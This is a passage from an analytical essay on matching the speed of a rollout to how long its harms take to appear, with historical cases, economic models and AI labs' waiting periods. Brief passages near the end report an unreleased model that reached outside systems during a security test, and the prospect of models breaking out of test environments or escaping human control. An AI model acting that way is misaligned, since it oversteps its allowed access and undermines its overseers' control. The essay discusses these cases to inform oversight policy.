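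Every player in the beer game places one order a week, so the tests measure how well agents judge a delay, but not what happens when they can act a thousand times before the first result arrives.

### When people come to depend on the plan

Even if the agents know exactly how to reverse a plan, people may no longer want them to. Between 1954 and 1960 the Soviet government invested 44 billion roubles in the Virgin Lands. The government calculated, valuing the grain at market prices, that the campaign had earned 76 billion roubles. It had also built thousands of settlements there, with schools and hospitals, so by the time Khrushchev accepted that the soil needed protection, stopping would have meant closing towns. Prishchepov and colleagues give the settlements as a reason why the farming could not end quickly.

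The 1990s gave some idea of what closing the farms might have involved. In Kostanay, one of Kazakhstan's main grain provinces, the cultivated area fell by more than half between 1991 and 1999. The population fell from 1.24 million in 1990 to 995,000 in 2000. The whole Soviet economy had collapsed, so the loss of farmland explains only part of the population decline, but a government that had closed the farms on purpose would have had to find homes and work for the people it displaced.

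Faster rollout gives this dependence more time to grow before anyone recognises the harm. When the irrigation ministry stops after seven years, the average field has had water for three and a half years if people built the canals, and for six years if agents did. The agents' canals also reach more land, so more farmers have borrowed against their fields, and more pump suppliers and grain mills have opened to serve them. Salt has also had longer to build up in each field, so the damage per hectare is probably worse.

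As a scheme grows and ages, more people have a reason to oppose halting it, so the ministry may take longer to act even after it accepts the evidence. The committed-share formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a constant response lag.

Automation could reduce one kind of dependence. The steppe needed settlers partly to drive tractors, while a scheme run by AI agents and robots might create far fewer jobs to lose. But customers and lenders would still depend on the scheme, and it might be harder to replace. If a ministry dismissed the engineers who ran the old water system, agents could restore the old canals within months, but there might be nobody left who knew how to manage them.

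## When is a slower rollout the better choice?

Waiting has a value of its own when nobody can undo a plan and the delay will teach its planners something they need to know. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that the chance to learn strengthens the case for postponing development of wild land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

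### The value of waiting

Suppose a ministry is considering a plan that would run for two periods of several years each. In each period, the plan gains 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it is harmful. The ministry puts the chance that it is harmful at 30 per cent.

The plan's expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 per period, so if the ministry acts now and can't turn back, it can expect to gain 2 over two periods. If it waits one period and learns in that time whether the plan is harmful, it gains nothing in the first period but goes ahead in the second only if the plan is sound, so it can expect to gain 0.7 × 10 = 7.

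| Situation | Act now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, and one period of waiting reveals any harm | 2 | 7 |
| Reversible, and any harm shows after one period of use | 8 | 7 at most |
| Nobody learns anything within the two periods | 2 | 1 |

In the reversible case, acting now gains 1 on average in the first period. The ministry then drops the plan if it has proved harmful, so the second period is worth 7. In the last row, the ministry learns nothing by waiting and loses a period of the plan.

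In the top row, a planner who ignored the chance of learning something would value waiting at 1, but its true value is 7. The difference of 6 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and there is something to learn.

If the chance of harm were below 20 per cent, acting at once would be better even for the irreversible plan. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, waiting is better as long as there is more than a one-in-six chance that the delay will show whether the plan is harmful. Longer plans justify longer waits. If the plan ran for ten periods, the ministry could spend eight of them waiting for an answer and still do better than by acting at once (14 against 10).

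A planner can also pay to make a plan easier to reverse. In the example, being able to turn back raises the value of acting now from 2 to 8, so a ministry that cannot wait should pay up to 6 for it. A ministry that can wait should pay at most 1, because waiting already avoids most of the same loss. The builders at Sanmenxia did not plan to wait, so the open outlets Huang Wanli proposed would have been well worth their cost.

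When planners can choose any size of first step, the chance to learn isn't always a reason to take a smaller one, because they may learn from the step itself.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Learning by doing* means discovering harms by using something at a larger scale, which favors a faster rollout. *Learning by waiting* means discovering them as time passes at a fixed scale, which favors a slower one.

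Suppose a new treatment harms one patient in 10,000, and does so at once. The chance of seeing at least one case among n patients is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

With 30,000 patients this is 95 per cent. It makes no difference how quickly they receive the treatment. Clinics that treat 1,000 people a month would need two and a half years to reach 30,000, and a system that reached 100,000 people a day would need about seven hours. In both cases about three patients come to harm along the way. So for harms like this, speed brings the answer forward at no extra cost, provided that somebody is watching and can stop the treatment straight away. (If stopping takes a week, the fast system harms about 70 more people and the clinics probably none.)

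Doctors may also see a case without recognising what caused it. If the same illness affects one person in 1,000 anyway, doctors would expect about 30 ordinary cases among the 30,000 patients, and three extra cases would be too few to distinguish from normal variation.

Suppose a treatment causes a harm that takes twenty years to develop. Treating 30 million people in the first year would produce no cases that year and about 3,000 cases twenty years later, and treating more people would not make the cases appear sooner.

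When harms are slow to appear, planners need a small group of early users and then a long wait before everyone else starts. A rollout that reaches everybody in its first year has no such group, because its first users start at most a year before its last. Delaying the whole rollout wouldn't help much either. If nobody took a new drug for twenty years, laboratory research might reveal something, but no patient could develop a late side effect from it.

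Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's original argument had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the developer does. That assumption is more reasonable for a forest, since people can find out how much they value it without cutting any of it down, than for an untried irrigation scheme.

### If time alone brings the answer

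*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) contains the best-known model of learning about AI's risks by delaying its adoption. In the model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a flaw that will cause a disaster at some unknown date. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they continue to do damage.

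Every year without a disaster makes the flaw seem less likely. If μ is the believed chance that the flaw exists and λ is the rate at which a real flaw would reveal itself, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, the probability μ that the plan has a real flaw starts at 20 per cent, and such a flaw would take twenty years on average to show. If no harm appears, μ falls to about 8 per cent after twenty years and 3 per cent after forty.

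A sector should switch once

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if trapped

where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. With η at one half, the three factors multiply to 0.5 per cent a year at the start. A sector should therefore wait if the disaster would cost it more than 200 times what it would gain by switching this year. Sectors that could do the least damage switch first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up as the fear recedes.

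Surprisingly, it can be better to adopt a new technology more slowly when it improves faster. In the example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth in a technology can favour a slower rollout. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so with faster growth the possible damage grows faster too. Faster growth also means that waiting loses a smaller share of the technology's value. They discount the future at 4 per cent a year, so if output grows by 3.8 per cent, postponing it by a year loses only about 0.2 per cent of its value.

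That second reason makes the result fragile. With a discount rate of 6 per cent and everything else unchanged, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, so the order reverses. They prove only that faster growth reduces adoption after some date, and they stress how uncertain the true values are. The model therefore shows only that faster growth can call for slower adoption.

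The growth rate in the model is how fast the technology improves, not how fast anyone carries out a plan. An AI agent that digs canals five times faster makes quick adoption possible, but in the model that speed doesn't make quick adoption more desirable.

Without intervention, firms in the model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order if the uses that would harm society most would do little harm to the firms themselves.

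### If only use brings the answer

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption, that a harm can come to light in the first of two periods only if people are using the technology. The chance of discovery equals the share of people using it, so if half the sites have adopted a harmful system, there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody discovers the harm.

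The ministry's plan fits this model neatly. If the ministry can withdraw, its expected result is

x + (1 + 6x)

The first x is the average result in the first period. The bracketed part is the second period, when the ministry drops the plan if it has seen harm and otherwise adopts it everywhere. The total rises with x, so adopting the plan everywhere at once is best, with a value of 8.

If the ministry can't withdraw from sites it has already covered, it also expects to lose 6x² from the harmful ones. The total is then 1 + 7x − 6x², which is highest when x is 7/12. So the ministry should cover about 58 per cent of the sites in the first period.

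| How the harm becomes known | Best first step if reversible | Best first step if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| With time, even if nobody uses the plan | Everything (worth 8) | Nothing (worth 7) |
| Only through use | Everything (worth 8) | About 58% (worth 3.0) |

A plan that is likely to lose money can still be worth starting if the ministry can learn from the results. Suppose the chance of harm is 35 per cent, so the plan loses money on average and a ministry that could learn nothing would reject it. With learning, adopting a reversible plan everywhere is worth 6, because the ministry loses 0.5 on average in the first period and then keeps the plan only if it is sound. Adopting it remains worthwhile up to a 50 per cent chance of harm. Even if the plan is irreversible, covering 46 per cent of the sites is worth about 1 when the chance of harm is 35 per cent.

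These are good arguments for speed, but they depend on harm appearing within one period. Even if everyone used asbestos in the first period, the ministry would see no harm before its second decision. Gans's case for acceleration therefore applies much better to a faulty benefits system than to soil damage.

Gans calls the alternative to learning by doing "lab learning". The term covers both research, which AI may well speed up, and waiting for damage to appear in fields and bodies that are already exposed, a wait AI can't shorten. He also notes that laboratories do poorly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A short test might show that chatbots discourage students from doing their homework, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years.

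### Testing on a few people first

Many harms appear only through use but don't need everybody to use the thing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer who can try a new AI system on a limited group before releasing it to everybody. The chance that a test on m people produces useful information is

(m/κ)^α

where κ is the number of people needed for certainty and α is below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, then 100 testers give a 10 per cent chance and 2,500 give a 50 per cent chance. The first testers add the most, so when full release looks too risky it is still worth testing on somebody.

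In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers test on too many people and release too readily, because they bear only part of the harm and tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society. Taxes don't fully solve this, because a developer who thinks its system is safe expects to pay little in damages and so has little reason to hold back. A regulator could charge optimists more, but then every developer would claim to be a pessimist. In the model, a compulsory limited test, followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the system, gives the best result for society without the regulator having to know what developers believe.

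In a recent example of a slower rollout, Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their model that a withdrawn system does no further harm. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period carries no weight, so testing is pointless and the regulator should allow whatever looks good on average. This is too simple for many real plans, because a ministry might permanently ruin one district and still use what it learned there to save the others.

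The model allows short-run effects to differ from long-run ones, and some doubt remains after every test. But the test lasts for one period, and the regulator doesn't choose its length. For a harm that takes twenty years to appear, the length of the test matters far more than the number of testers.

### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale back down. It learns both as the scale grows and as time passes. Learning some facts may require both scale and time. Observing a thousand users for twenty years could miss a rare side effect, observing a million users for one year could miss a slow one, and the two sets of results together could still miss one that is both rare and slow.

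The firm is more eager to expand than society is, because it either ignores some of the harm or keeps an unusually large share of the gains. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what the regulator should do to get the best worst-case guarantee when she can't tell how the firm learns.

One proposal is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts over time as she learns more. She works out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself, and makes that path the cap. Suppose she would cover 20 per cent of the country this year and 40 per cent next year if nothing bad happened. The firm may then cover up to 20 per cent this year. If bad news arrives, next year's cap stays at 20 per cent.

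If the firm knows no more than the regulator, this gives her the path she wanted. If the firm knows more, it might stop at 10 per cent. But a firm keener than society would go slower than the cap only if even it thought waiting was worthwhile, perhaps because bad news might still arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well, on average, when such a firm goes slower than the cap. They also show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, no other policy with the same guarantee would always be worth keeping once the regulator was partway through it.

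The proof doesn't establish how high the cap should be, and for a technology that looks safe, it could be high enough to have no effect. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee also doesn't necessarily give the best average result. The model assumes irreversibility, so it gives little support for capping plans that agents really can undo.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not favor delay in general. They call the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. That judgment is fair for harms that appear quickly, but three years without visible damage is much weaker evidence about effects that take ten years to appear.

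### What delay costs

In the ministry's example, the plan has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, and if it is, waiting one period gives up a gain of 10. Some of these losses are as permanent as soil erosion, since a patient who dies while regulators study a good drug can't benefit from its later approval. Even the prospect of regulation can cause losses. Gans cites work by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that liability law would be extended.

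Waiting can also leave an organisation no better prepared. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. A firm that waits keeps its options open but builds no skill of its own, whereas running a pilot develops that skill and still leaves the larger decision for later.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by a different economist from Gans, is a rare attempt to estimate what is lost through delay. It models the danger that people lose control of AI, rather than that obedient agents carry out a bad plan, but the same method can be applied to both. In the model, a laboratory first spends all its computing power on safety research and then follows its original development path, up to a year late. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for this to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent at full speed to 8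 per cent. Customers lose all the value of the laboratory's services for the first two years and 13 per cent of their value over five. These figures come from one forecasting group's judgements rather than from data.

Gan's laboratory can accept the delay because its computing power quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it can follow its old path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. Fast AI agents make waiting easier to accept in a similar way. Suppose that in January 2030 they irrigate a trial district of 50,000 hectares, which takes about five weeks. The ministry waits until January 2036 to find out about the salt, and the agents then build the rest in just under two years.

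| Schedule | Finished | Average years of water per field by 2040 | Land already irrigated in January 2036, when the ministry learns of any salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no waiting | January 2040 | 5 | 600,000 ha |
| Agents, no waiting | January 2032 | 9 | 1,000,000 ha |
| Agents, with a trial district | End of 2037 | About 3.4 | 50,000 ha |

The agents finish two years ahead of the human schedule even though they do almost nothing for six years. But farmers get less water before 2040 than human builders would have provided, and much less than agents that didn't wait would have. The comparison also depends on the problem showing up in a small district, which may not happen with groundwater.

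### Rivals who do not wait

A government that waits may lose its place to one that doesn't. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 2, so the ministry can tolerate a large loss to a rival. If a competitor's head start cut the gain from a sound plan from 10 to 3, waiting would still be slightly better, but it would be worse if the gain fell below about 2.9.

Some leads are too short to allow a wait for slow harms to appear. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If a harm takes six years to appear, the leader would learn very little about it from a one-year pause, and could give up its lead without finding out whether the plan causes that harm.

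Whether rivals weaken the case for waiting also depends on who suffers the harm. If one country had stopped making CFCs while the rest carried on, it would have lost the business and still suffered most of the ozone damage. But if a neighbouring country rushes to irrigate its land, the damage falls on its own fields, and a ministry that has waited can learn from it without suffering the same harm. Many public plans have no rival. A country doesn't fall behind others by taking longer to change its disability payments, though a minister facing an election may feel pressure to hurry.

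### Can going faster be safer?

The most interesting argument against delay is that slowness can itself be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, look at catastrophes that would end civilisation or ruin it permanently. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then the sum, over every level of technology, of

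risk per year at that level × years spent there

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each stage. If the world must pass through a stage with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent if the stage lasts twenty years and about 10 per cent if it lasts ten. Speed can't make the final outcome worse in this model. If the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, it is better to get there sooner, and if it doesn't, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed.

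Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so growth may make the later stages safer. In a newer version of the work (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

Some risks come from taking a step rather than from staying in a dangerous situation, and moving faster doesn't reduce them. In Russian roulette, for example, pulling the trigger twice as fast doesn't change the total risk of a fixed number of pulls. The philosopher David Thorstad also objects that people have mostly asserted, rather than shown, that the present danger is temporary.

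Their own counterexample is the most relevant to slow harms. Suppose technology makes the world riskier as it advances, while protection improves only with the calendar:

yearly risk = A(t) / (1 + t)²

Here t is time in years and A(t) is the level of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, total risk is 2, which gives a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If A accelerates, growing like (1 + t)^1.5, protection can't keep up, so total risk grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

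A flawed irrigation scheme is much closer to the counterexample than to the simple model, because people learn how to protect the fields by watching groundwater over several years.

But the simple model fits plans that replace something harmful. Each year that a city takes to replace its lead water pipes, people keep drinking lead, so only a considerable danger from the new pipes would justify a long trial. In the two-period example, the ministry loses nothing while it waits. If it lost more than about 3.8 per period under the existing situation, acting at once would be better than waiting, even though the plan is irreversible and has a 30 per cent chance of doing harm. A district in a famine could easily be losing more than that, and its farmers might sensibly choose to have water now even if it meant salt later.

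## How can the pace of a rollout be matched to the delay of its harms?

Planners who decide to wait must still choose how large to make the first step and how long to watch it. Ecologists, drug regulators and software companies have methods for making these choices, but they developed them for harms that appear after very different delays.

### Scott's four rules

Near the end of *Seeing Like a State*, Scott gave planners four rules, which Working Library's *Take small steps* quotes in full. Planners should assume they can't know a plan's effects in advance, so they should take a small step, observe, and then plan the next one. They should prefer steps that are easy to undo. They should leave room for surprises, for example by preparing farmland to grow any of several crops. And they should assume that people who join the project later will know enough to improve the design.

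The first rule doesn't specify how long to observe. Small steps protect people only if the wait between them is at least as long as the delay before the harm appears. Someone who ploughed a small piece of steppe in 1954 and watched it for a year would have seen a good harvest, but on the heavier soils the damage was still about six years away.

The second and third rules are useful even when nobody knows the lag. Open outlets at Sanmenxia would have helped whether the silt took two years to become a problem or twenty. The fourth rule is harder to follow when agents work quickly. If agents finish irrigating a region in two years, no farmer will have used a canal for more than two seasons by the time the agents dig the last one, so what farmers learn later can improve only repairs.

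### Adaptive management

In 1978 the ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues proposed *adaptive management*, in which managers treat a policy as an experiment. The managers write down what they expect to happen, measure what happens, and adjust the policy.

The United States has set hunting rules for mallard ducks in this way since 1995. The Fish and Wildlife Service uses several models that disagree about how hunting and breeding affect the population. After each spring's count, it gives more weight to the models that predicted the count better:

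new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to the actual count

Suppose two models start with equal weight, and the year's count is three times as likely under the first as under the second. The weights become 75 and 25 per cent. After a second year with the same ratio, they are 90 and 10 per cent. Mallards suit the method because they breed every year, so each count arrives in time for a new decision. If each result took five years to arrive, the same two updates would take ten years.

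Managers often never run the experiment. In 1997 Carl Walters, who helped develop the method, reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in. Only seven had led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those were well designed.

### Drug trials

Drug companies test a new medicine on more people at each stage. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people for several months, phase 2 up to several hundred people for as long as two years, and phase 3 between 300 and 3,000 people for one to four years. After approval, in what is often called phase 4, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects from ordinary patients.

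These stages work well for harms that are fairly common and appear within four years. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, caused a harm that was rarer and took longer to appear. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from the 1940s, hoping to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The cancer affects about one exposed daughter in 1,000, usually in her teens or twenties. If a modern phase 3 trial had given DES to 3,000 pregnant women, they would have had about 1,500 daughters, one or two of whom would have developed the cancer long after the trial closed.

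The Boston doctors needed only eight patients to find the link, because that cancer was almost unknown in young women and seven of the eight mothers had taken DES. Surveillance is much less effective when the harm looks like an ordinary illness. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and it stayed on sale from 1999 until 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial made the added risk clear.

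### Staged software release and the CrowdStrike failure

Software companies often send a new version to a small share of users first, called a *canary* group. If this group reports no more crashes than other users, the company widens the release to perhaps 10 per cent of users, then 50, then all. The process may take a day or a week.

The American security company CrowdStrike skipped this step on 19 July 2024. At 04:09 Universal Time, it sent a small file to Windows computers running its Falcon program, to help them recognise a new kind of attack. The file made Falcon look for a twenty-first input when the program supplied only twenty. Falcon then read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

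CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including those of airlines and hospitals. The delay before the crashes was only minutes, but the file spread even faster. Withdrawing it did not repair the computers, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file. CrowdStrike did not report until 29 July that about 99 per cent of its Windows systems were running again.

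CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent the smaller files to everybody at once, partly because attackers move quickly and customers are unprotected while they wait for an update. Earlier files of the same type had worked since March, but none had used the twenty-first input. After the July crashes, CrowdStrike added tests and a check on the number of inputs, began releasing these files in stages, and let customers control when they received them. If it had sent the July file to one computer in a hundred and waited two hours, roughly 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

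A staged release can still miss a fault that takes longer to appear than the stages last. Microsoft's Azure cloud service failed on 29 February 2012 because a program tried to issue security certificates that would expire on 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. No canary group could have found the fault in the previous three years unless testers had changed the clocks. A company that widened its releases after a month would also have misread Facebook's clickbait experiment, in which activity rose at first and fell only later.

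### A pilot followed by a fast rollout

All these methods involve trying part of a plan and then waiting. Fast agents greatly change what planners gain by waiting. Suppose a plan has a rollout time of 20 years and a stopping delay of five years, and agents can carry it out ten times faster.

If the agents start everywhere at once, they finish in two years, three years before anybody could stop them. They could instead build 5 per cent of the plan in about five weeks, let people watch that part for five years, and then build the rest in 1.9 years. In the table, a site's wait is the time from the start of the plan to the day that site opens.

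| Schedule | Finished after | Average wait for a site | Share built when people can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, no pilot | 2 years | 1 year | 100% |
| Agents, 5% pilot | 7 years | 5.8 years | 5% |
| People, no pilot | 20 years | 10 years | 25% |
| People, 5% pilot | 25 years | 14.8 years | 5% |

The agents with a pilot finish 13 years before people working at the old pace, and they put a fifth as much at risk. In general, suppose a rollout takes T years at the old pace, agents work s times as fast, and harms take D years to appear. A rollout by agents with one full wait then takes T/s + D years. It finishes sooner than people at the old pace whenever D is less than T(1 − 1/s), which is 18 years here.

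If the plan is good, the pilot deprives people of the same amount of benefit whether agents or humans do the building, because it postpones 95 per cent of the sites by five years either way. But it gives far more protection when agents build, cutting the share of sites at risk from 100 per cent to 5, compared with a cut from 25 to 5 for human builders. The time that agents save also leaves room for more waits. Three five-year waits plus two years of work take 17 years, which is less than the 20 years the rollout used to take.

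### When a pilot misses the harm

Some harms appear only once a plan is large. In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils in 79 schools to smaller or ordinary classes, and those in the smaller classes learned more. In 1996 California began paying schools to cut classes in the early grades from about thirty pupils to twenty, and most did so within a few years. Schools needed thousands of extra teachers, and the share of teachers in those grades without full credentials rose from about 2 per cent to more than 12. Tennessee's experiment could not have revealed this harm, because it was too small to cause a teacher shortage.

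Suppose that in the twenty-year plan, the damage starts only when 10 per cent is complete, and people need another five years to recognise it and stop. The 5 per cent pilot would show no damage, so the agents would go on to build everything. Human builders at the old pace would have stopped at 35 per cent. A single pilot followed by fast work can therefore turn out worse than slow work with no pilot.

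Agents could instead build up to 5 per cent, then 20, then 80, with a five-year wait after each step. They would find this harm with 20 per cent built. But if it took 25 per cent of the plan to cause the damage, they would find it only at 80 per cent, while the human builders would have stopped at 50. Smaller steps would help, but a schedule with five waits would take 27 years.

A pilot can also miss a harm because of where it is run. Officials like to choose districts with good managers and willing residents, which may be unusually safe. Suppose a plan covers 400 districts, 40 of which have soil that irrigation will ruin, and the pilot covers 20. If planners pick the 20 at random, they have about a 12 per cent chance of missing the bad soil entirely. If they pick one block of neighbouring districts that all share a soil type, the chance is about 90 per cent. They could do better than either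 by including every type of soil, though this works only for differences they know about.

Even a well-placed pilot can miss harms that appear only after an event such as a drought. If each year has a 10 per cent chance of drought, a five-year pilot has a 59 per cent chance of including none. It therefore makes more sense to end the pilot after a drought than after a fixed number of years. Planners can also spread the sites across several climates, or withhold water from a few plots to imitate a drought. If a harm takes thirty years to appear, no government is likely to run a pilot that long, so governments have to rely on early proxies for the outcome or on reversible designs.

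### Principals who will not wait

A pilot is useless if the principal doesn't wait for its results, and waiting is harder when agents work fast. A five-year wait is a fifth of a 25-year project built by people, but most of a seven-year project built by agents. Throughout the wait, the minister knows that agents could finish the rest in two years, and she may face an election in four, before the results arrive.

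There can be good reasons to expand a programme before its long-term effects are known. In 1997 Mexico launched a programme then called Progresa, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school and take them to clinics. In 1998 the government started payments in 320 of the 506 villages being evaluated and left the other 186 for comparison. By early 2000 it was paying families in the comparison villages as well. The payments seemed to work, and withholding them for longer would have been hard to justify. But researchers studying the long-term effects could then compare only villages where payments had started about a year and a half apart.

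Governments can make it harder to rush a rollout. A parliament could fund only the pilot and vote on the rest after the results, or fix the waiting period in law. An adaptive speed limit, which loosens as evidence arrives, can restrain an over-eager company, but a regulator who is just as eager will set it too high. Khrushchev removed the party leader who resisted him, so no rule of this kind would have restrained him for long.

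### What an obedient agent could do

An agent can reduce these risks without disobeying. Suppose a ministry tells it to irrigate a million hectares as soon as possible. Before starting, the agent could report that the canals will be finished in two years, but that salt usually takes about four years to damage crops and the ministry would need perhaps two more to confirm the cause. For a new kind of plan, the agent may have to report that nobody knows the lag, which is also useful information.

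The agent could then offer a second schedule with a trial district, and set out how much water farmers would lose by waiting. The choice is the ministry's, and if it picks the fast schedule, the agent digs at that pace. An agent that secretly slowed the work would be making the decision itself, and might well be wrong about the salt.

Most instructions also leave the order of work open. The agent could start on the land where salt is likely to rise soonest, so that the first signs of harm appear early. It could also leave some similar fields until last, which gives the ministry untreated land for comparison at no extra cost. In a two-year rollout, though, that comparison lasts less than two years. To extend it, the ministry has to agree to leave those farmers without water for longer.

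Finally, the agent could ask officials for approval before doing anything it can't undo, such as demolishing the old canals. It should keep these requests few, because officials who receive hundreds a day will approve them unread. The stepped rollout above would need only three, one after each wait. A ministry will say yes if no crop has failed yet, so the agent should also tell it when better evidence is likely to arrive.

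### Waits and halts in AI development

AI companies have begun to set waiting periods for their own models. They worry mainly that AI will help build its successors faster than people can check them. Although this differs from the problem of delayed harms, their choices give some idea of how long a wait a company will accept in a close race.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*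 (Häggström, 2026) quotes the proposed wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the two figures to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that may grow. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is sensible because people can learn about the model by using it while they hold back the use that worries them most.

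Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei thinks this is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

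| Measure | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed wait before a model helps to build others | 60 to 90 days at first | The date, unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | The date |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases of new frontier models | No fixed length | Better filters against misuse |

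Häggström finds the 14 days hopelessly short. If AI needs six more generations to pass beyond human control, he calculates, the waits total 6 × 14 = 84 days. The actual delay may be even shorter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waits into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

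Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. But delaying a particular model can be worthwhile even if it barely delays superintelligence, as long as testers have enough time to find what is wrong with the model. Two weeks might reveal that a model breaks out of its test environment, but neither two weeks nor 90 days could show whether doctors who rely on it lose their skills.

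OpenAI is working towards a condition for proceeding that is based on evidence instead of a date. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues certain large training runs. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company already contains models during research, watches them closely while its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when the public gets access. Like a drug trial, this approach exposes more people at each stage and is weak at detecting slow harms. If a harm takes ten years to appear, the evidence does not exist when the company has to write its safety documents.

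Companies also stop work after something has gone wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of this kind in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a security test. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built since then, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

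A 35-second response lag is very short and would have been valuable in the CrowdStrike failure, but it helps little with slow harms. If the irrigation ministry could stop all work in 35 seconds, its stopping delay would fall from seven years to six. Human builders would then have completed 60 per cent of the canals instead of 70, but agents working five times faster would still have completed them all.

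The 35 seconds also start only when somebody decides to act. Robodebt's ministers could have stopped the debt letters at any time but took nearly three years to do so. OpenAI's system also stops models if the control system itself fails, and that feature might have helped more. A government could likewise give its agents permission that expires every six months. Ministers would then have to sign a renewal to keep a disputed scheme going, whereas Robodebt continued for as long as they did nothing.
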